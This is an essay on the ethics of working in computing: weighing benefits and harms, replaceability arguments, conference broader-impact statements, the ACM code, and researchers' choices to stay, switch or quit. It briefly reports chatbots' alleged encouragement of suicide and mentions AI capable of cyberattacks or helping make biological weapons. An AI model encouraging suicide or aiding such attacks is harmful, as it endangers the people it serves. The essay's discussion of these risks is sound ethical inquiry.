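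People who refuse to add up computing's benefits and harms still have to make choices that involve both. A government that approves a coal-powered data centre has accepted its emissions in exchange for its services, even if nobody calculated the trade-off. Some choices don't need a common unit because one option is better in nearly every respect, as when a missile-warning system that checks its messages for errors is compared with one that doesn't.

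Adding up the benefits and harms can at least show which disagreements affect the verdict. Suppose one person thinks computing adds a 1% risk of extinction and another thinks it adds 5%. If they count only people now alive, and computing gives each of them one extra good year, the first person will conclude that it does more good than harm and the second will conclude the opposite, so they have good reason to keep arguing about the risk. If they also count 100 billion future people who gain nothing from computing, both will conclude that it does more harm than good, and it would be more useful for them to discuss whether those future people would really gain nothing.

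## What would a negative verdict ask of people who work in computing?

A programmer who accepts that computing does more harm than good still doesn't know whether to resign, because that verdict covers everything people do with computers, and one resignation removes almost none of it. The programmer needs to know the marginal effect of their own work, which can differ greatly from the average. If the danger of AI is what makes the verdict negative, someone who designs AI chips has a strong reason to reconsider their work, while someone who maintains payroll software has very little.

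### Would someone else do the work anyway?

People with doubts about a project often reason that refusing it would achieve nothing, because someone else would take it on. Let $B$ be the good that a piece of work does, $H$ the harm, and $r$ the chance that someone else would otherwise do it just as well and just as soon. The difference one person makes by doing it is then

$$D = (1 - r)(B - H)$$

If $r$ is 90%, that person makes only a tenth of the difference they seem to make. But if the work does net harm, they still do some net harm at any $r$ below 100%. The discount also applies to benefits, so a programmer who excuses work on surveillance because a colleague would have done it can't take full credit for a medical database the same colleague could have built.

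Each worker's share of the harm can be large even after a large discount. Suppose computing gives everyone now alive one extra good year but adds a 5% risk of extinction, for a net loss of about 8.3 billion expected years of life. Split equally among a hypothetical workforce of a million, the loss is 8,300 years each. Setting $r$ at 90% reduces this to 830 years, or about 20 lives of 40 years. Real shares are very unequal, and the 5% is disputed.

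A replacement rarely does the same work as the person who refused. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, stresses in *Are large language models worth it?* (2025) that people aren't interchangeable, and that nobody could move him to an arbitrary problem and expect work of the same quality. Someone asked to do harmful work has a reason to refuse if the replacement would be slower, but may have a reason to accept if the replacement would be more careless. Hiring a replacement can also take someone away from useful work. If a chip company hires an engineer who would otherwise have designed pacemakers, the main effect of the refusal is that less pacemaker design gets done.

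The argument that someone else would do the job anyway fails for groups. If fifty people could do a job, each can truthfully say that another would do it, but nobody would do it if all fifty refused. Becker (2018), in *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*, recalls that Google withdrew from a Pentagon project after its employees protested. Some philosophers reject the argument for individuals too. Bernard Williams imagined a chemist who is offered a job in weapons research and knows that a keener candidate will get it if he declines. Williams thought the chemist could still have good reason to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves.

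Funders may only speed up work slightly if technology companies already pay for it, but for work without paying customers, a grant can determine whether anyone does it at all. Carlini quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account of how, when the Chinese technology company Baidu raced to build its own version of ChatGPT, employees developing AI for drug discovery had to suspend their research and give up their chips. An outside funder could have made a large difference to the drug research but almost none to the chatbot.

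### Asking reviewers to demand the downsides

In 2018 Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers, the researchers who judge one another's papers and grant applications, should require authors to discuss all reasonable negative impacts of their work as well as positive ones, and to support both with evidence. At first, an impact might count as reasonable if the media had covered it widely. For instance, someone who invents a system for hiring people online to do small tasks would have to discuss the very low pay such systems encourage, and might call for minimum-wage laws to cover this work.

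If a project still seemed likely to do more harm than good, Hecht and colleagues proposed that the researchers first describe laws or other technologies that could reverse the balance. If nothing could, reviewers should be very critical of a grant application, since taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for research that hurts them. Hecht and colleagues would still publish a paper on such a project, but they thought that researchers who kept choosing harmful projects should find it harder to get jobs and promotions, as plagiarists do.

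That penalty could undermine the rest of the proposal, because researchers who admitted their work did net harm would give evidence against themselves. Plagiarism is also far easier to prove than net harm. Hecht and colleagues expected people to object that nobody can predict how others will use a technology. They replied that researchers already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits. This is a good answer to anyone who predicts only the benefits, though it doesn't make predictions of benefit or harm reliable.

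### What researchers wrote when a conference asked

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tried something similar in 2020. Every paper had to include a statement of its broader impact, positive and negative, although reviewers could not reject a paper for its statement alone. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers, which averaged 169 words. In about 10% of the papers, the authors effectively opted out, usually by writing that the requirement didn't apply to them. This happened in a quarter of theory papers, compared with 2% of those on applications.

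Authors used words meaning "positive" an average of 4.6 times per statement and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. Word counts are a poor measure of how carefully people thought, and Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors had investigated possible harms thoroughly. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. OpenAI described the technology's dangers at length in it but kept developing the same line of models, and released ChatGPT two years later.

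*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports a survey of 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper. Most had spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement, and more than 75% of those who submitted believed reviewers had ignored it. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued having to think about their impact. The survey was small, and people chose whether to answer it, so these percentages may not hold for the whole conference.

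*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) sorts the consequences described in a sample of 300 statements by theme, such as privacy, jobs and the environment. According to later researchers who drew on this work, the statements' authors rarely said who should prevent the harms they described, and seldom took on that responsibility themselves.

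NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. By November 2026 the guidance listed three sources of harm for authors to consider: a technology that works as intended, one that gives wrong results, and misuse. Authors may answer "No" if they explain why. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) does so, adding that it mentions benefits but no negative impacts. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reports no obvious or direct links to potential harms. These are only two papers, and both answers may be reasonable for work on statistical methods.

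Conferences on language processing also ask for ethics statements. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) covers 1,580 of them, and the average statement was shorter in 2023 than in 2022. Authors may have been losing interest or learning to be brief.

### Do these exercises change the research?

Interviews suggest that researchers think about consequences mostly after something has gone wrong. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists at North American universities, all doing applied work that the public might use. All 20 said that researchers should consider unintended consequences, and 18 had experienced some from their own work, but none looked for them proactively as part of their research.

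Thirteen of them made later decisions differently because of such an experience, including three who ended a project or dropped an idea. One changed research topics partly because of Reddit comments on a video of their project. Another worked on a computer-vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and accepted this because "that is kind of why they were funding us".

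The researchers blamed the pressure to publish quickly and the lack of an established method. Some relied on their university's ethics board to spot problems, but American rules prevent those boards from reviewing effects on society as a whole. Many thought their prototypes were too far from real products to do much damage.

Researchers in industry are closer to real products, but they also tend to leave the problem to someone else. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 of them from 12 companies. Many thought that the teams who build products should be responsible for any harm. Some didn't know whether their company would use their research, because confidentiality agreements kept the teams apart. Each excuse can be sincere, but together they let a harmful idea get from a university to millions of users without anyone examining it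 as a whole.

Stricter ethics rules get more attention but can encourage box-ticking. When the conference USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory for 2025, it rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, mostly because the section was missing. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 security researchers and found that their field seemed to be becoming more aware of ethics. But several warned that too many rules would lead people to have a chatbot write the section.

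A review of a project's risks to society can have more effect before the work starts, when researchers can still change the design. *ESR* (2021) describes a Stanford University scheme that withholds grant money until researchers complete such a review, which gives them a strong reason to cooperate.

Ethics committees could do the same for environmental harm, but most have no clear rule for it. Gold and Purves (2026), in *Pushing the Limits*, looked at 24 leading British universities and found research ethics policies for 22. Only 13 of these mentioned the environment, and the policies didn't specify how much harm would require a review. A project that involves no people or personal data can therefore use an enormous amount of computing power without an ethics review. Gold and Purves want universities to set criteria for such projects, but warn that researchers may ignore unrealistic ones.

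Nearly all of this evidence comes from what researchers wrote or told interviewers. A funder could find out how often a review changes a project by requiring reviews for a random half of its grants and comparing the two halves.

### The duty to avoid harm

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, asks its members to follow a code of ethics in which Principle 1.2 is "Avoid harm" (ACM, 2018). Under this principle, members should consider everyone their decisions affect, minimise all harm, and undo or reduce any they cause unintentionally. They should also report dangerous systems, and may have to become whistleblowers if their leaders do nothing. If a system is meant to cause harm, those responsible must make sure that the harm is "ethically justified".

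This last rule caused a dispute. In *ACM Code of Ethics*, published in Communications of the ACM, the task force that revised the code explained that some people thought an earlier draft ruled out military and police work, where some systems are partly designed to cause harm. According to a note on the new draft, the code did not prohibit work in the defence industry.

Becker objected that under the draft of Principle 1.2, the people building a weapon could now decide for themselves whether its harm was justified, whereas a scientist who wants to experiment on people needs approval from an independent board. The draft also didn't require the good to outweigh the harm. Becker pointed out that, because the duty to minimise harm covered only unintended harm, a team choosing between a bomb that disables electronics and a hydrogen bomb would have had no duty under the principle to pick the less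 destructive one. The final version requires members to minimise all harm, which answers only the last objection.

Don Gotterbarn, who led the revision, put the duty more simply in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018). He said programmers should ask whether to facilitate things that are bad for society, and he thinks the code's answer is always no. Taken literally, this rules out the excuse that someone else would do it. But almost any improvement in chips or algorithms makes something bad slightly easier, and the code doesn't explain how to weigh that harm against the improvement's benefits. ACM has a committee that rules on complaints, but it has little power over researchers and companies outside the society.

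### Why one researcher at a time may not be enough

The 2024 essay "Is Computing a Discipline in Crisis?", in Communications of the ACM, argues that neither individual researchers nor single conferences can deal with the dangers of AI, just as individual action can't stop climate change. It calls for collective action but says the field is probably not organised well enough to take it. Several rival societies run the main AI conferences, and past attempts to bring two of them together failed. University researchers are comfortable with the ACM code, while many researchers in industry work for companies that put profit first and have far larger budgets.

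The essay proposes that a professional society lead a discussion across the field. It also calls for someone to take over the work of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which dissolved in 2013. A discussion would be a modest start, because a society can't make companies follow its conclusions, though governments could compel them, for example by limiting the computing power used for AI.

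The comparison with climate change may even overstate what one person in computing can achieve. Someone who stops flying usually reduces emissions a little, while an engineer who resigns may be replaced within weeks. However, a few researchers are hard to replace, and a public refusal can help others act together.

### Carrying on, switching, declining or leaving

Many people in computing can reasonably carry on with their work even if the field as a whole does net harm. Someone who improves weather forecasts adds little to the danger from AI and probably saves lives. Carrying on is harder to defend for people whose work directly makes the most advanced AI more powerful, unless they expect that AI to turn out well or think they can make it safer from the inside.

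Carlini works for a company that trains large language models, and has said publicly that he would not work there if he thought the models were definitely net negative for society. He also notes that he would benefit financially from their success. He takes present harms seriously, including chatbots' alleged encouragement of suicide, which has led to lawsuits. He also takes the possibility of human extinction seriously, though he disagrees with most of the argument that it is certain. He thinks there is a good chance that the models will be extremely valuable, but says "I don't know" when he asks whether they are worth it.

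He has therefore shifted his work from problems such as tiny changes to a photo that make a program mistake a cat for guacamole. He now spends about half his time on dangers he once considered science fiction, including AI that can carry out cyberattacks or help people make biological weapons. He also recommends writing down in advance what would change one's mind. For example, a researcher might support publishing models openly only as long as those models can't easily help someone build something as destructive as a nuclear weapon.

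Carlini's case for switching to safety research is stronger than his case for staying at an AI company. He estimated that about 80% of the papers at a 2025 conference on language models were about making the models better, and 10 to 20% were about safety. If 100 researchers were split in the same proportions, moving one from improving models to safety would reduce work on better models by about 1% and increase safety work by 5 to 10%. But safety research can also help a company sell more powerful models, so the gain may be smaller than this.

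Someone more worried about ecological limits could switch to longer-lasting devices or benign computing, or try to cut their field's emissions, as the Dagstuhl participants have promised. This would do little about the danger from AI, but it requires less confidence about the distant future.

Declining certain projects suits people who can recognise a harmful use and have other work to do. A PhD student interviewed by Do and colleagues described a supervisor who rejected an idea because it could have harmful uses. Few people would hear of such a refusal, but it may be more effective than a public resignation because it leaves no finished method for others to copy. Refusing is easier for a professor with a permanent job than for a student who needs a publication or an employee whose visa depends on the company.

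Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a program that recognises objects in video fast enough to track them live. In February 2020 he announced that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy. Two months later, other researchers released a new version of YOLO. Redmon could withhold his future work, but they could still build on the code he had already published.
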